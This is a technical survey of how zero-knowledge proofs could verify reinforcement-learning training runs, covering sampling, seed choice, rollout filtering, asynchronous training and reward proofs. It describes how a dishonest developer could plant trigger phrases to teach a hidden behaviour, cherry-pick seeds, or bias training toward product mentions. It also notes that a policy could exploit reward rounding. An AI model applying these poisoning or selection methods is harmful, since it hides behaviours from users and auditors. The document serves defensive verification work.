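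The developer supplies a sorted copy of the list and proves that each entry is at least as large as the one before it. The developer must also prove that the copy contains the same numbers as the original. To do this, the proof subtracts every entry in each list from the same random number and multiplies the results. With the random number 10, the list 3, 1, 2 gives 7 × 9 × 8 = 504, and the sorted copy 1, 2, 3 gives 9 × 8 × 7 = 504. If the developer replaced the 3 in the copy with a 4, the product would be 432. In a large finite field, two lists with different entries have only a negligible chance of giving the same product. To filter tokens, the proof would also have to keep each token's identity attached to its score.

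Wang built this for ZK-DeepSeek, an integer version of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3, but used it to select experts, the sub-networks the model uses for each token. Proving the selection for 24 tokens, with 256 scores each, took 2,447 seconds on a workstation. As a rough extrapolation, if the time grew in proportion to the number of scores, one pass over DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens would take around 14 hours. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster, but a developer would still be better off avoiding the sort.

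For top-p, the developer can claim a threshold. With p at 0.9, the surviving tokens in the example need a combined weight of at least 1,801 out of 2,001. Suppose the developer claims a threshold of 301. The tokens that weigh at least 301 add up to 1,901, which is enough, but those that weigh more than 301 add up to only 1,600. The threshold must therefore be 301, and "odd" drops out. The proof compares each token's weight with the threshold and computes two sums, without sorting the tokens.

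Song uses this method and gives an equivalent test for a single token. The token survives if the heavier tokens together hold less than p of the total weight. The tokens heavier than "wet" hold 80 per cent, so "wet" survives. The only difference from a sorted top-p filter is that every token tied at the threshold survives.

The same idea works for top-k if the developer proves that exactly k tokens reach the claimed threshold and the rule covers ties. The first version of FlashProve-Next has no top-k filter, so it doesn't apply the default top-k of 20 for Qwen3, the open model family that Song tests. The missing filter may matter little for reinforcement learning, where developers often sample without one so that the rollouts follow the policy's own probabilities.

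### Drawing by adding noise

Gumbel-max sampling is an alternative that needs no running totals. The sampler draws a separate random number u for each candidate token and converts it to noise with the formula −log(−log u). It then adds the noise to the token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest sum. This noise makes the chance of picking each token exactly equal to the token's probability.

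| Token | Log-probability | Random number | Noise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sunny" | −0.69 | 0.30 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| "cold" | −1.20 | 0.70 | 1.03 | −0.17 |
| "wet" | −1.90 | 0.10 | −0.83 | −2.73 |
| "odd" | −3.00 | 0.90 | 2.25 | −0.75 |

This draw selects "cold". To prove it, the developer shows that no other sum exceeds −0.17. Without a top-p filter, the proof doesn't need softmax, because the logits divided by the temperature can replace the log-probabilities. This adds the same constant to every sum, so the draw selects the same token.

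But every token needs its own random number, and the proof has to show that each one came from the seed. The model Qwen3-0.6B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Song estimates that an earlier design, with noise for every token and a sort for top-p, needed about 218 committed values per vocabulary entry, or about 33 million values to check one draw.

FlashProve-Next combines the two sampling methods to avoid most of this work. It divides the vocabulary into buckets of 32 tokens, adds up the weights in each bucket, and uses Gumbel-max to choose a bucket. It then uses a single random number to pick a token inside that bucket by inverse CDF.

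With buckets of two in the weather example, "sunny" and "cold" share a bucket that has a total probability of 0.80. Within that bucket, "cold" is chosen with probability 0.30/0.80, so its overall probability is still 0.30.

Qwen3's vocabulary fills 4,748 buckets. One call to a keyed hash function provides noise for 16 of them, so a draw takes 297 calls, plus one to choose a token within the selected bucket. By Song's count, this needs about 1/56 as much hashing as generating noise for every token. The target for the whole check is 13 to 24 committed values per vocabulary entry.

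A single bucket for the whole vocabulary would need even less hashing, but Song rejects it because the proof has to tolerate small rounding errors in the logits. With one long list of running totals, that tolerance would let a dishonest developer claim a very unlikely token whenever the random number fell close to its interval, a problem that small buckets limit.

The proof recomputes the logits from the committed hidden state and output matrix, so the developer can't make them up. The sampling rule then uses only three floating-point operations per token, and the rest is integer arithmetic that the sampler and the proof carry out identically.

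The developer has to use this sampler when generating the rollouts. In Song's tests on a consumer GPU, the sampler slowed generation with Qwen3-0.6B by 3.8 to 7.2 per cent. In tests of 40,000 draws, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary softmax sampling.

### Checking a finished response in one pass

A proof that copied token-by-token generation would be very large. Without reusing earlier work, generating a 512-token response means processing one token, then two, and so on up to 512, for a total of 131,328. Inference engines avoid this repetition by storing earlier results, but then the proof has to model reads and writes to memory. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by proving that the finished response is correct.

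The logits at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so once the response exists, the developer can feed all of it through the network together and get the logits for every position in one pass. The developer then proves, separately for each position, that the logits and random number for that position give the token that appears there.

Suppose the response is "cold and wet". The proof must show that the model sampled "cold" from the prompt, "and" from the prompt plus "cold", and "wet" from the prompt plus "cold and". If a dishonest developer had changed "and" to "but", the proof would fail at the second step.

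If every check passes, generating the response again from the same seed would give the same text. The first token would match, so the second draw would start from the same context and match as well, and so on. The developer still has to generate the rollout one token at a time, but the proof can handle all positions in parallel.

Gailly and colleagues report proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. At 86 tokens a minute, a 1,000-token rollout would take about 12 minutes to prove.

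The README for *DeepProve*, the code from Lagrange Labs, where several of the researchers work, gives lower speeds of 67 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 27 for Gemma 3, using 512-token sequences on one 24-core server. Neither the README nor the paper's abstract gives the size of the Gemma model. The family ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so the Gemma speeds are a poor guide to how long proofs would take for a larger model.

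The company Attestable claims to be much faster, at 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single GPU. But according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August Attestable had released nothing that outsiders could use to check the claim.

### Which systems prove the draw?

DeepProve's README describes proofs that run "from token embeddings through to next-token argmax". Argmax, or greedy decoding, picks the token with the highest score, so the computation being proved includes no random draw.

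Greedy decoding is almost useless for GRPO. Eight greedy rollouts from the same weights and prompt would be identical, and a fixed reward checker would give them all the same reward. None would score above or below the group's average, so the model would learn nothing from them.

DeepProve could probably support random sampling without a complete redesign. A greedy proof already shows that one token's score is at least as high as all the others. For Gumbel-max, the developer would add noise to the scores before that comparison and prove that the noise came from the seed. The extra computation would come mostly from the hashing, which Song's buckets reduce.

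zkGPT covers less of the process. Qu and colleagues prove GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core server, and Gailly and colleagues describe it as a partial implementation for a single token. The constraints in zkGPT cover matrix multiplication, attention, normalisation and an activation function, but not the choice of a token. The system also treats the embedded input as public, which would be a problem for a developer who wants to keep the training prompts secret.

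ZK-DeepSeek targets a far larger model, but Wang times individual components, not how long it takes to generate a complete token. Wang lists a sampling module as part of DeepSeek-V3's pipeline but doesn't describe a proof for it.

| System | Authors | Tested on | Where the proof ends | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | Qu and colleagues | GPT-2 | The network's output, before the choice of a token | No |
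| ZK-DeepSeek | Wang | Components of DeepSeek-V3 | The network's layers, including the choice of experts | No |
| DeepProve | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | The highest-scoring token at every position | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Song | Qwen3-0.6B, among others | The token that the keyed sampling rule picks | Yes, at the positions it checks |

Song reports running the sampling check over the full vocabulary of Qwen3-0.6B as part of a larger proof. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified that the check always accepts an honestly sampled token if rounding errors stay within the declared limits. The speed and accuracy measurements are Song's own.

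### A few planted tokens

Song designed FlashProve-Next for customers who pay for one model and worry that the provider is running a cheaper one. Such a swap affects a large part of the response, so checking a sample is enough. After the provider commits to the computation, a hash of the commitments selects which parts to check, including 105 draws from the generated tokens.

The default guarantee covers only responses in which at least half of the tokens break the sampling rule, so a provider could replace just under half of a response's tokens without making the proved statement false. Song states that the system is not meant to protect against small changes to the output.

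In reinforcement learning, small changes can matter a lot. Suppose a dishonest developer plants a five-token trigger phrase in a 1,000-token rollout to teach the model a hidden behaviour. Even if the proof failed whenever one of those five tokens was checked, 105 random checks would miss them all about 59 per cent of the time. If a check did hit one, the developer could change the random salt in its commitment to get a new set of positions to be checked.

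Lowering the threshold helps only a little. To guarantee that fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens break the rule, the proof needs 691 checks of the generated tokens. If its other checks increase similarly, proving takes about 6.6 times as much work, and the rollout could still contain almost 100 planted tokens.

A proof of training would therefore have to check the draw at every position, as well as the network computation behind each set of logits. One way to do this would be to combine DeepProve's complete pass over the finished response with FlashProve-Next's sampling rule, but nobody appears to have built that combination.

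## How can a developer show that rollouts were not selected after sampling?

A valid proof for a rollout shows that the model produced that text from a particular seed, but not how many other seeds the developer tried first. Suppose 10 per cent of the model's responses to a prompt mention the developer's own product. If the developer tries eight seeds, it gets at least one such response with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 per cent. It can then prove that response and never mention the others. The developer only has to sample the rejected rollouts, which takes far less computation than proving them.

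Selecting rollouts after sampling can teach the model a habit even if every reward is correct. Suppose the model solves a mathematics problem half the time, and 10 per cent of its answers mention a certain product, whether they are right or wrong. The developer wants a group of eight rollouts in which four correct answers mention the product and four wrong ones don't. Since 5 per cent of responses are correct and mention the product, finding four takes about 80 draws on average. In the resulting group, the responses that mention the product get the higher rewards, so GRPO makes the mention more likely.

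Selecting rollouts after sampling only works for behaviour the model already shows. A trigger phrase with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing would take about a billion draws to find.

### Seeds that the developer can't choose

Committing to the seeds before the run doesn't rule out selection if the developer chooses the seeds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put a seed for every rollout into the training specification, but they don't specify in their list of requirements where the seeds come from. The developer could first do the whole run in private, try several seeds for each rollout, and then commit to the ones whose rollouts it preferred. The official run would reproduce those rollouts exactly.

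Alternatively, a developer could derive the seed from the training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, hash the whole dataset together with a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The number lets developers repeat an experiment with different seeds, but a dishonest developer could use it to try more than four billion seeds. Choi and colleagues say that their protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data is unknown in advance. A developer could hash the prompts and the starting weights instead, but the freely chosen number would cause the same problem.

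*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) takes its random bits from the Merkle root of the committed data and hashes the root again whenever it needs more, so the developer can't freely choose a seed. But changing one character in an unimportant example changes the root, so the developer can keep making such changes until they get random bits they like.

Retries do much less harm when one master seed determines a whole batch. In a batch of 1,024 rollouts, about 102 would mention the product by chance. A developer who picked the best of eight master seeds would raise that to about 116 on average, or 11 per cent of the batch. If the developer could try eight seeds for each rollout separately, the share would be 57 per cent.

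To prevent retries altogether, the developer should take the seed from a public random source after publishing its commitments. One such source is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes new random numbers on a schedule. The developer commits to the starting weights, the prompts and the rules of the run, and the beacon's next number becomes the master seed. Hashing that number with the step, prompt and rollout numbers gives each rollout its own seed. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) does something similar for supervised training, with seeds from the latest block of a blockchain. Anyone who prepared a run in advance would have to train again with the new seed.

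The order of events matters, so somebody has to timestamp the commitments. Akgül and colleagues suggest that a notary, such as a public registry, record them before training starts. The registry should also list abandoned runs. Otherwise, the developer could register eight runs, finish them all, and show the auditor only the one it preferred.

One number from the beacon is enough if the developer has nothing left to decide during the run. If it can change the prompts or the learning rate partway through, it can work out what each option would produce before choosing. The developer should therefore make each such decision before the beacon publishes a fresh number, then use that number for the rollouts that follow.

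To keep the seeds secret, a developer can derive them with a verifiable random function and a secret key. The developer must register the key before the beacon publishes its number, because otherwise it could try many keys. Wong and colleagues combine a registered key with a seed from the blockchain.

The relation also has to specify the random number generator. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, produced identical random numbers from the same seed on five kinds of GPU only for arrays of up to 40,960 entries. At 40,961, an older GPU gave different results. An array of sampling noise for every token in Qwen3's vocabulary would be much larger. A keyed hash like the one in FlashProve-Next avoids this problem because its output doesn't depend on the hardware.

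### Counting every draw

Assigned seeds don't prevent selection if the developer can skip some of them. For example, if 64 rollouts have assigned seeds and the developer can train on any eight, it can choose the eight it prefers. The relation therefore has to include a number for each rollout and, for each one, require the developer either to train on it or to discard it under a declared rule.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already use a running counter for computation. The proof of each step adds that step's operations to the previous total and checks that the new total is below a declared limit. A rollout counter could work the same way, with each step starting from the previous step's final count.

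Wong and colleagues solved a related problem for their blockchain, where miners answer queries and use the answers as lottery tickets. A miner with ten answers could otherwise try 1,023 combinations of them. Their protocol uses the hash of each answer as the randomness for the next query, so a miner who drops or moves an answer must redo all the later ones. Generating rollouts in sequence like this would be too slow for reinforcement learning, where developers generate thousands at once. Numbered seeds let developers generate them in parallel.

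The counter can't show that the developer made no extra draws in private, but those draws are harmless if the developer has no choices left that they could influence.

The developer still chooses the prompts, so it can test them on the starting model before committing and fill the dataset with those that bring out the behaviour it wants. If the product appears in 10 per cent of responses overall but in 80 per cent of responses to shopping questions, a dataset of shopping questions achieves more than selecting seeds would. No cryptographic check prevents this, so somebody has to inspect the prompts. The order of the prompts is easier to control, and *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* derives the order of training data from the Merkle root.

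### Rollouts that honest training discards

A rule that the developer must train on every rollout would be simple to prove, but honest developers often throw rollouts away. One reason comes from GRPO itself. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RollVerify*, write the advantage of a rollout as

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A group whose rewards are all equal teaches the model nothing, as with greedy decoding, so many developers drop such groups and sample others to fill the batch. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits this technique, called dynamic sampling, to DAPO, a GRPO variant.

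This can discard a lot of data. If the model solves each problem 90 per cent of the time, about 43 per cent of groups have eight correct answers. To fill a batch of 128 groups, the developer has to sample about 225 groups, or 1,800 rollouts, and throw away 776 of them. The relation then needs another line:

batch = Filter(all rollouts, all rewards)

To prove that it dropped a group correctly, the developer must prove the sampling and the reward for all eight rollouts, but not the backward pass. In this example, it must prove 76 per cent more rollouts than the model trains on. The filter must also take groups in numerical order and stop at the 128th that passes. Otherwise, the developer could keep sampling and choose among the groups that pass.

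The developer can reduce the computation needed by committing to the discarded rollouts and proving only a random sample of them. If the developer wrongly dropped 10 of the 97 discarded groups, checking 20 would catch at least one of them about 91 per cent of the time. If it wrongly dropped only one, the chance would be about 21 per cent. The auditor has to choose the sample after the developer commits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make such choices with a separate audit seed that stays sealed until the developer can no longer change the record.

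*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a record that commits to every batch and update as training proceeds. An auditor with the model and the training data can also use the record to check that a particular sample was not used in training. This could expose a developer that trained on a rollout it claimed to have discarded. But a rollout that the developer neither used nor recorded would leave no trace, so the numbering is still necessary.

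Length limits are easy to include in the relation because they depend only on the text. A response breaks a limit of 16,384 tokens if none of its first 16,384 tokens is the end-of-response token.

Timeouts are harder because a proof can't verify how long a rollout took. The same problem arises when a developer starts more rollouts than it needs and trains on the ones that finish first. The developer could slow down a machine that is producing an unwanted response without changing the proof. Replacing the timeout with a length limit solves this.

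Rollouts can also fail because machines crash. According to its documentation, the training service Fireworks AI drops rollouts that fail for known temporary reasons, up to a limit. Such a limit reduces selection but still allows some. A developer who can discard 5 per cent of rollouts as failures can remove every example of a behaviour that appears in 3 per cent of them, even one that training would have discouraged with a low reward. A stricter rule would require the developer to rerun a failed rollout with the same seed and weights, which should produce the same text unless the model was using outside tools.

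### Older weights and responses with several authors

Many training systems let generation run ahead of training because generating text takes most of the time, over 70 per cent according to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash. A few very long responses can leave the other GPUs idle. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time on separate GPUs.

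Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) surveyed 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries and found that they had converged on this design. Some systems replace the weights while the model is mid-response. The research firm SemiAnalysis calls PipelineRL, which does this, the de facto implementation in open-source reinforcement learning. The widely used libraries OpenRLHF and verl also support partial rollouts. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* explains that a single sample can contain tokens from both old and new weights, and verl's *Recipe* describes how to pause responses during a weight update and resume them afterwards.

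Support in a library doesn't show how many developers use the feature. The blog post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* claims that nearly all major open-weight releases use asynchronous reinforcement learning, which is plausible but hard to check. Less information is public about closed models.

If the weights change from version 40 to version 41 during a response, the sampling condition becomes

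segment 1 = Sample(weights 40, prompt, seed)

segment 2 = Sample(weights 41, prompt + segment 1, seed)

The relation has to reference the weight commitment for each segment and specify the token at which the second segment starts. It also has to specify what happened to the intermediate results that the inference engine had stored for the earlier tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report for a language model, states that the model's training system keeps these results when the weights change. The second segment then depends on both versions of the weights, because the model generates it using the new weights and stored results computed with the old ones.

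Other systems may recompute the earlier tokens with the new weights, which makes the proof longer. For a response with three segments of 1,000 tokens each, the proof would cover 6,000 token positions (1,000, then 2,000, then 3,000), compared with 3,000 if the system kept the stored results.

Asynchronous training also gives the developer new ways to select. If the developer can sample from any of the last four versions of the weights, each seed can produce up to four different responses. If those responses were independent, the chance that at least one mentions a product would rise from 10 per cent to as much as 34 per cent. Choosing when to switch weights within a response would allow even more responses per seed. The relation should therefore fix both choices by a rule, such as switching only after a set number of tokens.

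Age limits create a similar problem. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) points out that a rollout can fall behind the current weights both while the model is writing it and while it waits for training. The developer controls the queue, so it could keep an unwanted rollout waiting until the rollout is too old to use. Motif 3's system discards rollouts more than one update old, but it also labels each one with the training step for which it is eligible. If the relation fixed those labels in advance and the developer had to wait for late rollouts, the developer couldn't use delays to select rollouts.

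RollVerify, the training method that Yao and colleagues propose, adds another kind of filter. After each update, it compares the old and new probabilities of every token in the unfinished responses. If a token's probability has changed too much, it cuts the response there and has the new model write the rest. A proof would have to cover the comparison, the cut and the replacement text. It would also have to number each attempt at the rest of the response, so that the developer couldn't keep cutting and regenerating the text until it liked the result.

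Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with RollVerify took 57.5 GPU days and reached an average score of 57.2. Training that always used fresh rollouts took 98.1 GPU days and reached 57.3. Ordinary partial rollouts took 51.6 GPU days, but the average score fell to 45.9.

A developer who wants to prove a run would probably do better to accept the slower method, which waits for the slow responses so that every rollout in a batch comes from one committed set of weights. In these tests, it took about 1.7 times as much GPU time as RollVerify. The added time is small compared with the time needed for proving, since VeriLoRA's proof of a single fine-tuning step took more than 100 times as long as the step itself.

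## What does it take to prove a computed reward?

Even a developer who has to train on every rollout could steer the run with false scores, so the proof must also cover the reward condition, reward = R(prompt, rollout). If R is a reward model, the developer has to prove a pass through a neural network for each rollout. If R is a reward checker, the developer has to prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. Depending on the program, that proof can take almost no compute or more than the proof for the neural network.

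### Splitting a reward model into small tasks

A typical reward model is a language model with a different last layer. It reads the prompt and the response, then multiplies the hidden state at the last token by a list of weights to get a single number. It doesn't generate any text, so the proof doesn't have to cover random sampling.

Liao and colleagues built VRMaaS for companies that sell reward-model scores. The system records this computation as an ordered list of up to about 32,000 small tasks. The arithmetic tasks are matrix multiplication, addition, entry-by-entry multiplication and equality checks. The lookup tasks cover range checks and functions such as the exponential.

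To prove a softmax, the prover looks up the exponentials, adds them, looks up the reciprocal of the total, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal to get the final weights. Range checks confirm that the rounding stayed within the declared limits.

The equality checks show that the output of each task is the input of the next. Without them, a developer could compute one layer correctly and then feed different numbers into the next, so proving every task separately would not prove the score. To save work, VRMaaS combines matrix products of the same shape. It multiplies each claimed product by a random number, adds up the results and checks only the sum. If any product is wrong, the sum has a negligible chance of passing.

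### Attaching the score to the right rollout

A correctly computed reward is no use if the developer can attach it to a different rollout. Liao and colleagues tested a generic proof of inference on two very small models and found that it still passed after six kinds of substitution, including a different request, a different model commitment and different rounding rules. The proof passed because the statement it proved left those details out, not because the cryptography failed.

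In VRMaaS, a request identifier combines hashes of the prompt and the response with a random value. A commitment fixes the reward model's weights, and a configuration identifier fixes the scale factors, lookup tables and rounding. Liao and colleagues tried 13 kinds of tampering on complete proofs at each of three combinations of model size and length, and the auditor's checks rejected all 39 attempts.

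For a training run, the request identifier would also need to include the run, the step and the rollout number, so that the developer couldn't reuse a high score. The developer would have to commit to the reward model's weights and the configuration before the run starts.

### Time per score

The tests used reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 GPU. The table lists the main stages' times in seconds. The totals also include preparation, a check by the developer and the export of the finished proof.

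| Model and length | Integer forward pass | Proving the computation | Binding the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 256 tokens | 1.28 | 6.74 | 37.87 | 49.8 |
| 1B, 1,024 tokens | 6.86 | 28.23 | 55.40 | 94.3 |
| 3B, 512 tokens | 5.57 | 14.15 | 94.32 | 122.9 |
| 8B, 512 tokens | 11.10 | 20.74 | 154.63 | 206.1 |

Each row is based on only one to five runs, but weight binding clearly takes most of the time, between 59 and 77 per cent. Binding the weights means proving that the polynomial values left at the end of the sumcheck protocol match the commitment. The developer evaluates the polynomials at random points that depend on the request, so it can't reuse work from an earlier score.

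That makes sense for a service that scores responses for separate customers. A developer who scores a whole training batch with one reward model could probably prove all the scores together and bind the weights once. With the 8-billion-parameter model, separate proofs for 1,024 responses of 512 tokens each would take about 59 hours on one GPU. Binding the weights once would reduce this to about 15 hours if the other costs stayed the same. Liao and colleagues combine this work only within a single request, so the saving is untested.

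An auditor can check a score in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds, fast enough to settle a dispute over one payment. But checking a single training step with 1,024 scores from the largest model would take more than an hour, so proving a full run would require folding these checks into the run's recursive proof. VRMaaS also produces a 164-byte proof for blockchain contracts, but it covers only some of the auditor's checks and can't replace the full proof.

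The full check also gives the auditor some information about the weights, because the auditor sees the values of the weight polynomials. Each value combines many weights, so a few values reveal little, but a training run would produce new values for every score. Liao and colleagues suggest using commitments that hide these values.

### When rounding changes the order

VRMaaS proves an integer version of the reward model, which doesn't give exactly the same scores as the original. Liao and colleagues compared the two on 200 pairs of responses for each of 12 combinations of model size and length. The two versions ranked 93.5 to 99 per cent of pairs in the same order, depending on the combination. Agreement was lowest at 1,024 tokens for each of the three models.

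| Model and length | Average error in the score | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, 128 tokens | 0.09 | 1% |
| 8B, 128 tokens | 0.11 | 2.5% |
| 3B, 512 tokens | 0.74 | 2.5% |
| 1B, 1,024 tokens | 0.91 | 6.5% |
| 3B, 1,024 tokens | 1.73 | 5% |
| 8B, 1,024 tokens | 2.33 | 6% |

The average error is a poor predictor of how many pairs change order. In the second and third rows, the error grows sevenfold but the share of changed pairs stays the same. A pair changes order only if the difference between its two errors exceeds the original gap between the scores. For example, if rounding adds 5 points to both scores, their order stays the same.

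In one pair from the 8-billion-parameter tests, the original model scored the two responses 29.00 and 30.50, and the integer version scored them 37.82 and 35.62. Both scores rose by more than 5 points, but the first rose by 3.70 more than the second. That was larger than the original gap of 1.50, so the ranking reversed.

Suppose these two responses formed a GRPO group. With the original scores, the first response is 0.75 below the group's average, so training makes it less likely. With the integer scores, it is 1.10 above the average, so training makes it more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds a training method around the robustness of the advantage's sign. Errors can also matter when the order stays the same, because a change in the gap between scores changes how strongly each response counts, whatever scaling the algorithm then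 applies within the group.

A changed order isn't always a worse judgement. Measured against the benchmark's labels, the integer version was more accurate than the original in five of the 12 settings, less accurate in five and equally accurate in two. Most of the differences were only a few pairs out of 200. The largest was a fall from 87 to 83 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model at 1,024 tokens, a setting that Liao and colleagues say needs finer rounding. For shorter responses, the integer version seems to be a slightly different reward model of about the same quality.

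The developer should therefore declare the integer version to be the reward and use its scores in the update. If the developer trained with the original scores but proved the integer ones, the reward condition would remain unproved. Allowing a tolerance between the two scores wouldn't help much. To cover even the average error in the last row of the table, it would have to be 2.33 points in either direction, so a dishonest developer could reverse the order of any two responses scored less than 4.66 points apart.

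Using the integer scores slows training, though, because the update can't start without them. The developer can generate the proofs later, but in this prototype the integer forward pass alone takes 11.1 seconds for a 512-token response with the largest model. Scoring 1,024 responses one at a time would take about 3.2 hours on one GPU, or 3 minutes if the developer split them across 64 GPUs.

Training might also exploit the rounding, because it favours any text that scores well, even if only because of a rounding error. If rounding added more points to longer responses, for example, the policy would learn to write longer ones. Nobody appears to have tested this with VRMaaS. The tests also used benchmark pairs instead of rollouts from a single policy. Such rollouts are probably more alike, so their scores would be closer and rounding would change their order more often. For the 8-billion-parameter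 model at 1,024 tokens, ten of the 12 pairs that changed order had close scores to begin with.

### Proving that the reward model read the response

The proof in VRMaaS starts from the hidden states that enter the first layer. It doesn't cover tokenisation, which splits the text into tokens, or the embedding step, which turns each token into a list of numbers. A dishonest developer could therefore supply the hidden states of a better response and get a valid proof of that response's score. The request identifier would contain the hash of the real text, but the proof doesn't link that hash to the hidden states.

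The developer also supplies the position of the last token, where the reward model computes the score. If a response ended with an insult, the developer could give a position just before it, and the reward model would score only the polite part.

The embedding step should be easy to add, because each token selects a row from a committed matrix. If the policy and the reward model use the same tokeniser, the developer can take the tokens and the response's true length directly from the proof of sampling. If they use different tokenisers, the developer has to turn the rollout back into text and prove that it tokenised the text correctly for the reward model.

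Some reward models write text before they give a score. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trains a generative reward model, based on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, to rate answers to open-ended questions from −5 to 5. VRMaaS doesn't cover such models. Proving the score would mean proving every token the reward model writes. But a reward model doesn't need varied outputs as a policy does, so the developer could have it always pick the most probable token. DeepProve, the system of Gailly and colleagues, already proves text generated this way by small models.

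### Four kinds of reward checker

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaced the reward model with a checking function, partly to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The function is usually a set of rules, but it can also be a model, such as one that decides whether two expressions are equivalent. In that case, the developer still has to prove a neural network's computation, as with a reward model.

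| Checker | What the program does | Main difficulty for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer matching | Finds the final answer and compares it with the known one | Rules for finding the answer in the text |
| Symbolic mathematics | Decides whether two expressions are equal | A large library that sometimes misses equal expressions |
| Unit tests | Runs the model's code on chosen inputs | Long programs that may use clocks, files or threads |
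| Formal proof checking | Checks every step of a proof in a language such as Lean | Turning the model's text into the form that the checker reads |

Exact matching is the easiest reward to prove. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, when a question has a reference answer, a response earns 1 for matching it and −1 otherwise, plus a separate reward for the right format. Comparing the answers takes a few operations, but the rule for finding the answer in the response needs more care. A response might give 12 as its answer and later correct it to 15. If the last answer counts, the developer must prove that no other answer follows 15, which takes a scan of the remaining characters. Even so, the work is tiny compared with a pass through a language model.

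Exact matching would reject x² + 2x + 1 when the known answer is (x + 1)², so some checkers use a symbolic mathematics library. The library tries a series of rewriting rules and may stop without finding a match. A short derivation could justify a high reward by proving that two expressions are equal. But the developer also has to prove the low rewards, and showing that the library found no match requires proving its whole run.

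When the reward comes from unit tests, the developer has to prove that code written by the model produced certain outputs. If the reward is all or nothing, proving a reward of 1 means proving that every test passed, while a reward of 0 needs proof of only one failed test.

### Proving that a program ran

Writing separate field equations for every checker would take too long, so developers can use a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a simulated processor with a proof system built around it. The developer compiles the checker into the processor's instructions, often from the open RISC-V design, and runs it.

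A simple checker might load the model's answer, load the known answer, compare them and write the reward. The zkVM records the processor's state after each instruction. If the answers are 42 and 41, the registers hold 42 after the first instruction, both numbers after the second, and the result of the comparison, 0, after the third. The proof shows that the record starts with the declared program and the committed inputs, and that each state follows from the one before it. It also shows that every value read from memory is the value the program last wrote there.

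Longer programs work the same way. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who base their design on a zkVM called RISC Zero, the system cuts a run into segments of about a million processor cycles, proves them in parallel, and combines the proofs recursively.

In *microLean and macroLean*, a course project at MIT, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the resources needed to prove a Lean checker's execution. They compiled an existing checker written in Rust and ran it in SP1, another zkVM.

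| Theorem | Lean without a proof of the run | Proof without zero knowledge | Proof with zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-not-not-A implies not-A | 1.2 ms | 11.9 s | 909 s |
| n + 0 = 0 + n | 2.3 ms | 104.7 s | 1,144 s |
| n + m = m + n | 2.6 ms | 120.3 s | 957 s |

Proving the run without zero knowledge took about 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as checking the theorem in Lean, and proving it with zero knowledge took about 370,000 to 760,000 times as long. These ratios are rough because the first column measures Lean itself and the others measure the Rust checker. The theorems are also far simpler than those a language model would train on.

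Most of the time in the last column comes from a final step that wraps the first proof in a small, private one. That step has 27.6 million constraints however long the program is. A developer could probably combine the proofs for a whole batch first and then wrap the result once. GPUs would also speed up the wrapping.

Figures from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how long unit tests would take to prove. They assume that one GPU can prove about a million constraints a second, and they treat a processor cycle as taking about as much work to prove as a constraint. A test suite that runs for one second on an ordinary computer might execute 3 billion instructions, so proving it would take about 50 minutes, compared with 206 seconds for VRMaaS's largest model. Floating-point arithmetic takes even longer to prove, because a zkVM that emulates it in software needs about 1,000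 cycles for each multiply-add. A test that multiplies two 100-by-100 matrices needs a million of these, so proving it would take about 17 minutes.

### Lean proofs

Formal proofs seem well suited to zkVMs because a proof checker is small and gives the same answer every time. Wang and colleagues made only minor changes to theirs, removing its printing functions and multithreading, which SP1 can't run, and building the settings into the program instead of reading them from a file. A hash of the compiled program identifies it, so the auditor knows which checker ran. A developer could commit to its reward by putting the same hash in the training specification.

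They also moved the parser out of the cryptographic proof to save time. The zkVM receives a file that Lean has already processed, which contains every step of the argument. A language model writes something much shorter, such as a list of tactics (commands that make Lean search for the steps). Leaving out the parser is fine for their purpose, which is to show that somebody has a valid proof, but not for proving a reward. If the rollout's proof was wrong, a dishonest developer could write a correct one by hand, process it with Lean, submit the resulting file to the zkVM and claim a reward of 1. The relation must therefore include Lean's translation of the model's text as well as the final check, and the translation can take much more computation than the check.

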